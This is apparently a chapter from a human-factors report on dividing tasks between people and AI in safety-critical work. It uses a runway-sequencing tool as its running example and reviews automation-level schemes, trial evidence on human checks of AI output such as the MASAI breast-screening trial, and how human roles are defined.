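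Fitts's list gives designers little help with tasks that a person and a machine share. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 10 the computer decides everything and acts without human input.

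Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages. Each stage can have its own level. The examples in the middle column below come from SafeTeam. The ISA column is an illustration.

| Stage | Example | ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Electronic strips highlight an aircraft with a problem | Software collects aircraft, gate and taxi data |
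| Analysing information | A display projects one aircraft's approach path onto another's | A model predicts the landing time |
| Choosing an action | A warning system recommends one manoeuvre to avoid the ground | An optimiser chooses one order and shows it |
| Carrying out the action | Software hands an aircraft to the next sector once the controller has decided | None: the controller gives every clearance by radio |

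To use the method, the designer identifies the stages in a task and picks a level of automation for each. The team then evaluates the design, first for its effects on people, such as their workload and awareness of the situation, and then for reliability and cost. If the design fails either evaluation, the designer picks different levels and the team evaluates it again.

The level of ISA's third stage is hard to settle. It seems to be level 4 because ISA suggests one order, but Kirwan writes that if the controller does nothing, ISA "will implement the change" after a short time, which sounds like level 6. Stroeve and colleagues say only that the new order remains on the strips. The two accounts agree if "implement" refers to the displayed order. ISA can change the displayed order without the controller's approval, but it can't make BAW412 land or KLM321 wait. The analyst therefore has to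 assign separate levels to ISA's control of the display and its control of the aircraft.

A single level for the whole tool would hide this difference. SafeTeam compares such labels to a hotel's average review score, from which a reader can't learn anything specific about the menu or whether the rooms are clean. The four stages reduce this problem only if the analyst applies them to each task separately.

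The design loop has its own weaknesses. It assumes that the team already understands the task and can automate it without harm. The team may only find out otherwise during the evaluation, after spending much of the budget. Designers may also treat the levels as targets and aim for level 7 because it sounds more advanced than level 5. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that using levels of autonomy as a development roadmap had been unproductive. It argued that a mission involves many functions that change and overlap, and that each may need a different division of work between people and computers at a given time.

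### The European aviation categories

EASA's scheme has six categories, and ISA is in 2A. The descriptions below combine Kirwan's with those of Stroeve and colleagues, and the examples are the six assistants that HAIKU worked on.

| Category | Who decides and acts | HAIKU example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person decides everything; the AI gives basic support | Dashboard for analysing airport incidents; health chatbot for passengers |
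| 1B | The person decides with help from the AI | Cockpit aid that directs a startled pilot's attention |
| 2A | The AI proposes a solution; the person accepts it or finds another, and the AI acts only under the person's direction | ISA |
| 2B | The AI chooses solutions and acts on them; the person supervises and can override | Cockpit aid for choosing another airport (2A/2B) |
| 3A | The AI makes the decisions; the person has only limited authority to intervene | Traffic coordinator for drones and air taxis |
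| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no human operator | None |

Kirwan and Stroeve et al. describe level 3A slightly differently. Kirwan describes human oversight in which the person can intervene, while Stroeve et al. say that the person may intervene if the AI asks. The difference matters a lot when an operator sees a problem that the AI hasn't reported, so a team working at this level should write down which version it is using.

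The distinction between 2A and 2B has received the most attention. In 2A, which EASA calls *cooperation*, the AI helps the user achieve the user's own goal, and the tasks are divided in advance. The two don't need a shared understanding of the situation, and communication isn't essential. In 2B, or *collaboration*, the person and the AI work together towards a shared goal. They need a shared understanding of the situation and good communication because they can change their strategy and redistribute tasks as they go.

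COMBI, a cockpit aid for choosing another airport, is a borderline case. When bad weather closes both the destination and the planned alternative, a crew may need 12 to 15 minutes to weigh fuel, runway length, maintenance contracts and passengers' onward travel. COMBI proposes up to three airports in less than a minute. The pilots can question its choices against these factors, which Kirwan describes as a degree of negotiation, but they still select the airport.

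ISA is more clearly 2A, because its tasks are fixed in advance and the controller directs the traffic. It still has hints of 2B, because it changes the displayed order unprompted and one of its validation objectives requires it to detect when a controller's change has produced a poorer sequence and suggest a better one. That exchange would be rather one-sided, since the controller cannot tell ISA why the change was necessary.

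The team has to divide the tasks before it can assign a category, because the category depends on who decides and acts. The category then helps the team work out which of EASA's objectives apply, but it is little help in judging whether the division is good. Two tools could both be 2A even if one gave the user ten seconds to check a proposal and the other gave ten minutes.

### Stepwise allocation in nuclear engineering

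Nuclear engineers developed a more procedural approach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published research on it in 1983 that still supports its guidance in NUREG-0711, the document its staff use to review how plant designers have handled human factors. Dickerson and colleagues, who work for the NRC, reduce the basis of allocation to whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. The answer to both is rarely yes, so designers have to divide most tasks between people and machines.

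Designers start with a list of the functions the plant must perform. They first make any assignments that safety or regulation requires, then rule out assigning people or machines functions they can't perform. They decide the rest by weighing performance, workload, cost and similar factors. Each decision can change the tasks around it, so they then recheck their earlier decisions. The result is an allocation with a reason for each choice, which a regulator can examine and challenge.

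In runway sequencing, for example, suppose the rules allow only a licensed controller to clear an aircraft for take-off. That task goes to the controller, however capable the software (ISA) is. Either could predict landing times, so the team weighs the options and gives that task to ISA. This creates a new task, checking ISA's sequences, which goes to the controller.

The team then has to check whether the controller has time for it. If ISA changes the order 30 times in a busy hour and each check takes 20 seconds, checking takes

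30 × 20 = 600 seconds,

or ten minutes of the hour. If the controller can't spare ten minutes, the allocation fails, even though each assignment looked reasonable on its own. The team could have ISA suggest only changes that prevent a go-around, or add a second controller at peak times.

Designers of nuclear reactors can also build them so that some functions need neither a person nor a computer. In many reactors, the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor gets hotter, which prevents a runaway reaction. Other designs cool the reactor by natural circulation. A draft rule that the NRC introduced in October 2024 would require applicants to show how they divided safety functions among active systems, passive features and inherent properties of the reactor.

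These designs still depend on people. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a bypass valve left closed after maintenance, which could impair the natural circulation. The design removes the operator's task but makes the maintenance worker's more important. A runway has no equivalent of a self-limiting reactor, though larger standard gaps between aircraft would remove some of the close decisions and the need to check them, while reducing capacity.

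The weighing step is the procedure's weak point because it depends heavily on expert judgement. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed the methods published since 1983 and found that many were still qualitative and descriptive. They also doubt that assigning each task to either a person or a machine suits systems in which both could do much of the work.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes that designers rate a task's risk and complexity as low, medium or high, then choose one of three roles for the AI. The AI can work with little supervision on simple, low-risk tasks, or assist a person on tasks that fall in between. When a task is both risky and complex, a person leads and the AI takes an "adversarial" role, looking for weaknesses in the person's decision. The scheme also allows for preferences, such as a patient's wish for a nurse's company even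 if software could do part of the job equally well.

In the adversarial role, ISA would stay silent until the controller chose an order, and object only if a gap was too small. Controllers would keep practising their own judgement, but they might get the warning later. The scheme is useful for suggesting options like this one, but its rules are less well supported. Afroogh and colleagues say there is no justification for people working entirely without AI, but they also cite healthcare research which found that not using AI at all was sometimes best for patients at intermediate risk.

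### Interdependence analysis

All the methods so far deal with how to divide tasks. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) focuses instead on how people and machines depend on each other while they work. The method came from robotics and was meant to make robots more like "interdependent teammates" and less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines.

The analyst starts with a task breakdown, such as an HTA, and a list of the people and systems that could contribute. For each task, the analyst asks who or what could perform it and who or what could support the performer. The analyst then works out what the parties need from each other. Each may need to see relevant information (*observability*), anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it (*predictability*), or influence what the other does (*directability*). These needs become design requirements.

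Two rows for ISA might look like this. They are an illustration based on the published description of the tool.

| Task | Performer | Support | Must be observable | Must be predictable | Must be directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that an arrival is too fast | ISA, which can notice farther out than a controller normally would | Controller, who can call the crew to check | The aircraft's speed, its predicted landing time and how uncertain the prediction is | How small a gap has to become before ISA reacts | Controller can correct a landing time that is clearly wrong |
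| Settle the order of BAW412 and KLM321 | Controller | ISA, which proposes an order and a reason | To the controller: the old order, the new order and the reason. To ISA: whether the controller agrees | When ISA may change the order again | Controller can restore the old order before giving a clearance |

Some of these requirements are already in place. The display highlights BAW412's speed, and ISA gives a reason for the change. But ISA doesn't show how uncertain its prediction is, and the published description includes no way for the controller to correct a landing time.

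The second row shows a problem that the role table does not. When a controller disagrees with ISA's order, ISA has no sign of this until the controller clicks on KLM321 and clears it for take-off. Until then, the strips show an order that the controller has already rejected, which could mislead a colleague who takes over the position. A "keep this order" button would solve this but bring back the extra click that ISA's designers wanted to avoid, and the analysis does not settle which option is better.

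The method becomes laborious as more parties join in. If *n* parties could each perform a task, with any combination of the others in support, the number of possible arrangements is

n × 2ⁿ⁻¹.

For one controller and ISA, this gives 2 × 2 = 4 entries. Adding a supervisor, a second controller and a pilot gives 5 × 16 = 80 entries for each task. Many will be absurd, such as a pilot sequencing other aircraft, and the analyst can cross them out quickly. The rest still depend on someone's opinion of what each party can do, so a wrong opinion about ISA's reliability will lead to the wrong requirements.

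### Cognitive work analysis

Naikar and colleagues object that many allocation methods assume one person and one machine, whereas work in emergencies and military operations involves several teams and many pieces of technology. In field studies of such work, people took on each other's roles when necessary, sometimes without specific training. Naikar and colleagues doubt that designers can plan for every such case, so they want systems that can reorganise themselves.

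They propose *cognitive work analysis* as a way to design for this. The analyst starts with the limits on the work rather than the steps people follow. These limits are the work's purpose, the available resources, and what the rules and physics allow. The analyst then works out which people and machines could take part in each activity within those limits. The output is a map of possible arrangements, and the people doing the work choose among them as the situation changes.

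As another illustration, the map for a tower might include a controller working with ISA, a controller working alone, and a supervisor who sorts out the sequence while the controller talks to an aircraft that is going around. It might also include a controller who uses ISA's landing times but ignores its proposed order. The map would exclude arrangements in which ISA clears an aircraft. Designers could then check that the display supports each arrangement on the map. ISA's current display may not suit the controller who ignores the proposed order, because that order is ISA's main output.

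Much of the evidence for flexible arrangements comes from teams of people. A nurse who steps in for a colleague brings general knowledge of the ward, but ISA can't take over the radio when a controller is busy, or do much else outside its narrow task. Naikar and colleagues argue that flexibility will matter more as the abilities of people and machines overlap. This seems plausible for more general AI systems, but it is less relevant to a tool that predicts landing times.

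Flexibility also makes it harder to show that a system is safe. A team that allows six arrangements instead of one has to test all six and the changes between them. People also have to know at every moment who has authority. In a control room, it may be better to allow a few arrangements that staff have practised than to leave the choice open.

### Allocation while the system runs

Letting tasks move between people and machines during operation also adds flexibility. SafeTeam quotes the engineer William Rouse, who asked why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could do it acceptably. The software might take over routine work when an operator is overloaded, then give it back when the workload drops. Designers have to specify which tasks can move, what triggers the move and who can refuse it.

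Under Kirwan's classification, HAIKU's aid for startled pilots is a limited version of this. A startling event such as a lightning strike can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. Sensors measure breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and a trained model uses the data to detect startle. The system then compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires them to look, and highlights the right instrument. The pilot keeps flying and can cancel the help at any time.

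Kirwan reports that the aid helped airline pilots recover in two rounds of simulation, but gives no figures. Pilots may worry about who sees the recordings, because their licences depend on their medical fitness. A pilot who distrusts the sensors could refuse to use them, and the software would then have no basis for deciding when to help.

Choosing the trigger is difficult even without medical data. In an invented example, a tower tool takes over a task when traffic reaches 20 aircraft an hour and gives it back when traffic drops below 20. If traffic hovered around 20, the task would keep switching between the tool and the controller. Giving it back at 15 instead would reduce the switching, but the controller would still need a clear signal each time. According to Dickerson and colleagues, an evaluation found the NRC's guidance insufficient for reviewing these triggers and the changing roles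 of operators.

AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a whole task, breaking it down in a way that follows HTA and deciding whether the AI or a person should do each part. The agent calls on a person when that person has an ability it lacks or information it needs, or when the decision requires that person's authority. Each person fills in a questionnaire beforehand so that the agent has a record of what they can do and which decisions they want to keep.

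Tang and colleagues tried this with 32 people. Half planned trips and half wrote story outlines, and everyone used both the new system and an ordinary assistant running on the same model, GPT-4o. The travel plans averaged 86.7% accuracy with the new system and 72.7% with the ordinary one. Independent raters preferred the new system's stories more often. Writers reported less mental effort with the new system, but the difference was not statistically significant for travel planners.

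Some of the improvement may come from the new system's step-by-step guidance, which participants said helped, rather than from asking people at the right moments. Some participants felt "carried along" by it, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to address this. The problem matters little when someone is planning a holiday, but it would be worrying if they had to approve the shutdown of a power plant.

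For safety-critical work, the bigger problem is that the agent has to detect when it needs help. ISA gives no uncertainty estimates, so an agent built on it would have no obvious way to tell a doubtful landing time from a good one. It would fail to call the controller when the controller's judgement was most useful. Designers can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance which actions always require a person, such as giving a clearance, so that the agent decides whether to ask for help only on less important actions. They also have to make sure the person it calls knows enough about the situation to answer.

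### Tool or team member

People who use these methods disagree about whether an AI system is a tool or a member of the team. Which view they take affects what designers build and how operators behave.

Those who favour the team view argue from the need for coordination. SafeTeam describes adding a partly autonomous machine as in some ways like adding a team member, because it creates new needs for coordination and new ways for coordination to fail. Unlike a hammer, a system that acts on its own initiative may need to know what its user intends, and its user needs to anticipate what it will do. Designers who think of an AI system only as a tool may therefore give it good controls but neglect everything else it needs for joint work. Kirwan similarly argues that if an AI system shares tasks with the crew, somebody has to work out how it affects crew resource management, the teamwork training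 that airlines developed after accidents such as the 1977 collision at Tenerife.

Those who favour the tool view reply that a teammate is more than something people have to coordinate with. A human colleague understands the purpose of the work, can notice problems outside their own task, and can answer for a mistake. Kirwan, although he writes about human-AI teaming, calls current systems "idiot savants" and says that none of them has a mind or any understanding. He also warns that language models can make users feel they are dealing with a person. This can matter in safety-critical work because users may then credit a system with understanding it lacks.

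In Tang and colleagues' study, participants described the new system as a "partner", and one said that it interacted "as a friend". The designers had encouraged this by telling the agent to use casual language, humour and emojis. People may have enjoyed the work more as a result. Their comments show how easily a designer can produce the feeling of a relationship, but they are not evidence that the system was a better colleague.

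Naikar and colleagues take a middle position. They want people and machines to solve problems together, but say this doesn't necessarily mean giving AI human-like team qualities. Designers can adopt the team view's practical requirements, such as making the system's actions observable and predictable, without telling operators that the AI is a teammate. This seems the safest approach for systems like ISA. It may be harder to maintain for 2B systems, which negotiate with their users and may do so in conversation, but people must still be responsible for the outcome.

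Word choice matters most in training. A controller who thinks of ISA as a colleague might expect it to mention that a crew sounds confused on the radio, but listening for this is still entirely the controller's job.

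## What trials show when people and AI share a decision

Most of the allocations in the previous section leave a person to check what the AI proposes. In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article on industrial automation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that such a check is a safe choice, even though a person who spots an error can stop it and a person who spots nothing appears to do no harm.

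Bainbridge saw an irony in the left-over principle. Designers automate work because they consider operators unreliable, but then rely on them to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. People can't keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and the skills they need to take over fade without practice. Similarly, a firm installs a computer because it makes some decision better than the operator does, then expects the operator to judge whether the decision is right. If the computer weighs more information than a person can take in, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

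Zinsli and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI improves, because powerful language models make subtle mistakes that are much harder to detect than the crude ones weak models make. They conclude that people are not suited to supervising AI at all. The trial results are more mixed, but simple arithmetic shows why the worry is reasonable.

### How a check can add errors

Suppose the AI errs with probability *e*. The person catches an error with probability *d*, and wrongly overrides a correct output with probability *f*. Errors then get through in two ways, so the combined error is

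e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term covers AI errors that the person misses, and the second covers errors that the person introduces. With invented values of *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.01, the check helps a weaker AI and harms a better one:

| AI's error rate | AI errors missed | Wrong overrides | Error with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.98% | 1.78% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.995% | about 1.2% |

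The person is equally good in both rows. The new AI leaves fewer errors for the person to catch and more correct outputs for the person to change wrongly. The pair still does better with the new AI than with the old one, but the person's checking cancels much of the improvement.

Checking reduces error only if the person removes more errors than they add, which means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, this gives

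e > f / (d + f) = 0.01 / 0.61 ≈ 1.6%.

If a better AI also makes subtler mistakes, as Zinsli and colleagues expect, *d* will fall. At *d* = 0.3 the threshold rises to about 3.2%, so the check would do harm even when the AI errs 2% of the time.

The formula assumes that the person corrects every error they catch, but a tower controller might spot a bad sequence too late to do anything except order a go-around. The formula also assumes that every wrong override causes an error, but a controller who rejects a good sequence may choose another that is just as safe. In that case, *f* overstates the harm.

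The assumption that all errors are equally harmful matters most for safety. In the second row, the check removes 0.3 percentage points of AI errors and adds 0.995 points of human errors. It is still worthwhile if a missed AI error does more than about 3.3 times (0.995 / 0.3) as much harm as a wrong override. For ISA, that could easily be true if a wrong override only delays a departure, but not if the controller's own order brings two aircraft too close together.

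### What the meta-analyses found

Whether a shared decision counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a person working alone errs 3% of the time, the better AI alone errs 0.5% of the time, and the better AI with the check errs 1.2% of the time. The shared decision is then much better than the person's but worse than the AI's, and a trial that never tested the AI alone would show only the improvement.

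Researchers have collected hundreds of experiments that allow one or both comparisons. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies, mostly of AI that was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, drawing on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Both report Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. A positive value means that the person and AI together did better, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

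| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks and significantly better results in content creation tasks. It also found that the pair outperformed the stronger partner when that partner was the person, and did worse when it was the AI. This is consistent with a strong AI leaving few errors for a person to correct.

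The 2026 analysis found that people gained most from AI when the AI was the stronger partner, but that gain is relative to the person working alone. The result is compatible with the finding above, because a strong AI can greatly improve a weak performer's results and still do better without that person.

Pairs in the 2026 analysis also did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work might therefore be better than having both judge the same thing, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

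The evidence for the second comparison is weaker than for the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include a test of the AI alone, and excluding the outlying experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, since whichever partner did better in a small experiment may have been partly lucky. The gain over people alone tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

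AI agents did nearly all the searching, selection and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It also checked the data extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong figures.

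Neither average predicts what will happen in a particular control room, because results varied enormously between experiments, which mixed speed, accuracy and creative quality. The older analysis matches ISA more closely, because the newer one excluded simple predictive models. A skilled person can add a lot where the AI still makes a fair number of mistakes. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a multicentre study of X-rays in which two AI tools alone were 92.2% and 92.7% accurate, while radiologists with AI were 97.6% accurate. If the radiologists used those tools on the same images, they must have corrected at least two thirds of the AI's errors.

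### What happens when the AI's advice is wrong

Average performance can hide how people act when the AI is wrong, which is when a check matters. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Both errors lower *d* in the formula.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews experiments from medicine and aviation in which people made decisions with help from AI. In one, clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases with the help of an AI model. Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the clinicians' unaided level, which was not a statistically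 significant improvement over biased advice alone.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the advice could be biased before it did more harm than good. Taking the larger gain, the break-even share is

4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) ≈ 28%,

and with the smaller gain it is about 20%. Most tools that reach a hospital should do better than that, so the average clinician would probably benefit. But the bad advice may fall repeatedly on the same kind of patient, who would be worse off than with no AI at all.

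Across several other studies, clinicians using decision aids changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing the machine's advice. In another study, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart tracings fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Good advice can also help a great deal. In a trial on assessing chest pain, GPT-4, now an old model, raised accuracy from 47% to 65% in one group of patients and from 63% to 80% in another.

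People's predictions of their own behavior are a poor guide to *d*. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did in a simulator. If an analyst asked controllers whether they would notice a bad sequence from ISA, their answers could be just as confident and unreliable.

Experiments also tend to include far more machine errors than operators see at work. Participants who see the machine fail several times in an hour have a reason to stay alert. A controller who has seen hundreds of good sequences has learned that checking is usually a waste of time, so *d* could be lower in the tower than in the laboratory. Stein notes that exposing people to deliberate failures during training works better than only warning them that failures can happen, though it doesn't remove the bias.

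Adding a second checker may not help. In the formula, two independent checkers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, but if either can override the AI, they would also make nearly twice as many wrong overrides. With an AI that errs 2% of the time, the combined error rate would be 2.27%, worse than with no check. Real checkers also may not be independent. In one experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. However, people who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds.

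### The MASAI breast-screening trial

While the experiments on biased advice mostly tested individual judgements, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a whole screening process in Sweden's national programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each one.

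In the procedure described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests, and they could send difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

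*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results, including its main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines results from both publications.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
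|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, which was the trial's aim, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

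The rise in sensitivity needs some care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so for the AI group

338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding those early could help. Others might never have harmed anyone, but finding them would still raise the measured sensitivity. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue. Among invasive cancers, though, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 cases with AI and 67 without. Later screening rounds would show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

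MASAI is strong evidence that more human checking doesn't always reduce risk, since most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two and did at least as well. It doesn't show that people add nothing, because radiologists dismissed many of the AI's warnings and the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. The AI gave 3,800 examinations its highest score, and at least 91% of those women had no cancer detected, even assuming that every cancer found was among them. Radiologists had instructions to recall women whom the AI put in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

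MASAI used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, in a country that recalls few women. AI-assisted screening also found more cancers elsewhere. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 8.2 cancers found per 1,000 with AI and 7.0 without it in Denmark, and 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. Neither result came from a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gains.

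### Who should judge first

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's risk score before they read the images. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to keep these marks hidden until the end of their reading. The trial's designers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Expecting few cancers in low-risk images should reduce false alarms, and expecting more in high-risk images should reduce missed cancers. But a reader who expects to find nothing may overlook a cancer that the AI scored as low-risk. MASAI's overall results suggest that the benefits were at least as large as this harm, but the trial didn't compare its order of work with any other.

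*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes that comparison in theory. It calculates what share of the hazards in a design engineers would find if they used AI to look for them. It assumes that a person alone finds 85% and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Order of work | Hazards found, according to the model |
|---|---|
| AI first, then one person reviews its list | 68% |
| Person first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |
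| Three people and the AI work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |

The AI-first order scores so low in the model because the reviewer starts from the AI's list. They consider fewer kinds of hazard, spend most of their time checking the items already listed, and doubt any finding the AI did not make. Siddique assigns a number to each effect. Multiplied together, they leave the reviewer with 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 16.8% of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. A 40% cut in the time available reduces this further.

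None of these numbers comes from measurements of safety engineers, as Siddique makes clear, and the ranking depends heavily on one of them. The calculation for AI first includes the 40% cut in time, on the assumption that managers shorten the schedule once they see how fast the AI works. The calculation for person first leaves the cut out. If the person's initial ability falls by the same 40%, from 85% to 51%, the person-first result becomes

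0.51 + 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 67%,

about the same as AI first. With full time for both, AI first reaches 70% and person first keeps its 90%. So the model gives a reason to let people think before they see the AI's answer, but only if they get enough time to do it. It also counts only the hazards found and ignores false alarms.

There is less measured evidence on how the order of work affects results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish breast-screening study, in which the AI judged each examination independently and two radiologists read it without seeing the AI's result. Any examination above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than conventional reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*,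 one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

The joint discussion is useful because the AI can draw attention to a case but can't recall a patient, and a radiologist who missed something gets a second look before the decision. This should raise *d* without turning every false alarm into a recall. Towers often lack the time that hospitals have for such a discussion.

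*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reviews studies of lung scans in which radiologists saw the AI's marks either during their own reading or after it. The radiologists found more nodules with AI in both cases, but the data did not allow a direct comparison of the two. False positives per scan rose with AI in four of the five studies that counted them.

The argument for the person-first order is therefore plausible, but no trial has settled the question. ISA puts the AI first, because it may rearrange the strips before the controller has thought about the sequence. A simulator team could test the person-first order cheaply by hiding ISA's proposal on some runs until the controller has chosen a sequence, then comparing those runs with the others on the gaps between aircraft and the time each decision took.

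### What to measure before relying on a check

An analyst who wants to count a human check as a safeguard needs values for *e*, *d* and *f*, as well as the error rate of a person working without the AI. A trial therefore needs to test the AI alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. The AI-alone runs are needed to tell whether the check helps, and the person-alone runs are needed to tell whether the AI helps.

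The team also has to define an error before the trial starts. For ISA, an error could be an order that leaves a smaller gap than the rules require. If a controller rejects ISA's proposal, the team can replay the same traffic in the simulator with ISA's order and count the rejection as wrong if that order works better.

A good AI will normally make too few errors to measure *d* well. If it errs 0.5% of the time, 10,000 decisions would produce only about 50 errors. The team can insert errors deliberately, but 50 is still a small sample. If a controller catches 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.46 to 0.74. Inserting too many errors will also make participants suspicious, which would raise both *d* and *f* above their values in real work. It helps to spread the errors over long sessions with normal workload and not to announce them. The errors should be plausible,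 such as a landing time that is wrong by 25 seconds, because an absurd one tests only whether the controller is paying any attention.

A single average for *e* can lead to the wrong decision. In an invented example, 90% of ISA's proposals concern ordinary traffic, where it errs 0.2% of the time, and 10% concern unusual traffic such as military aircraft, where it errs 10% of the time. With *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.01 throughout:

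| Which proposals the controller checks | Overall error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18% |
| All | 1.46% |
| Only those for unusual traffic | 0.67% |

Checking only the unusual traffic is by far the best choice here, and checking everything is the worst. The gain depends on recognising the unusual cases in advance. The flight plan gives an aircraft's type, but an unusual wind may not be obvious until the predictions have already gone wrong. The table also counts all errors equally, so a team should recalculate it with realistic weights for how serious each error is before telling controllers that any proposals are safe to follow unchecked.

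## Defining the human role: authority, workload and skill

Telling a controller to check ISA's proposals only in unusual traffic adds one small task to a job that already has many. The next step is therefore to list everything allocated to each person and ask whether one person could realistically do it all.

The analyst lists that person's tasks, including the new ones the machine creates, and notes for each task who can stop or change the action and who is responsible for the result. The table illustrates this for part of the work around ISA, based on the published description.

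| Task | Who does it | Who can stop or change it | Who answers for the result | What it leaves for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict landing times | ISA | Controller, but only by ignoring the prediction or switching ISA off | Unclear | Judging whether the time is plausible |
| Put the strips in order | ISA | Controller | Controller | Noticing and checking each change |
| Clear aircraft to land or take off | Controller | Controller | Controller | The whole task |
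| Retrain the model | Developers | Air traffic organisation, by refusing a version that fails its tests | Unclear | Learning how the new version behaves |

The role must give the person enough authority to affect the results they are responsible for, enough time to do all their tasks, and enough practice to stay good at them.

### The hidden monitoring task

When a machine has the authority to do something and a person is responsible for the outcome, the person has to monitor the machine, even if nobody has listed monitoring as a task. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) credits this idea to a 1985 article by David Woods. The responsible person has to find out what the machine did, judge whether it was right, and perhaps step in.

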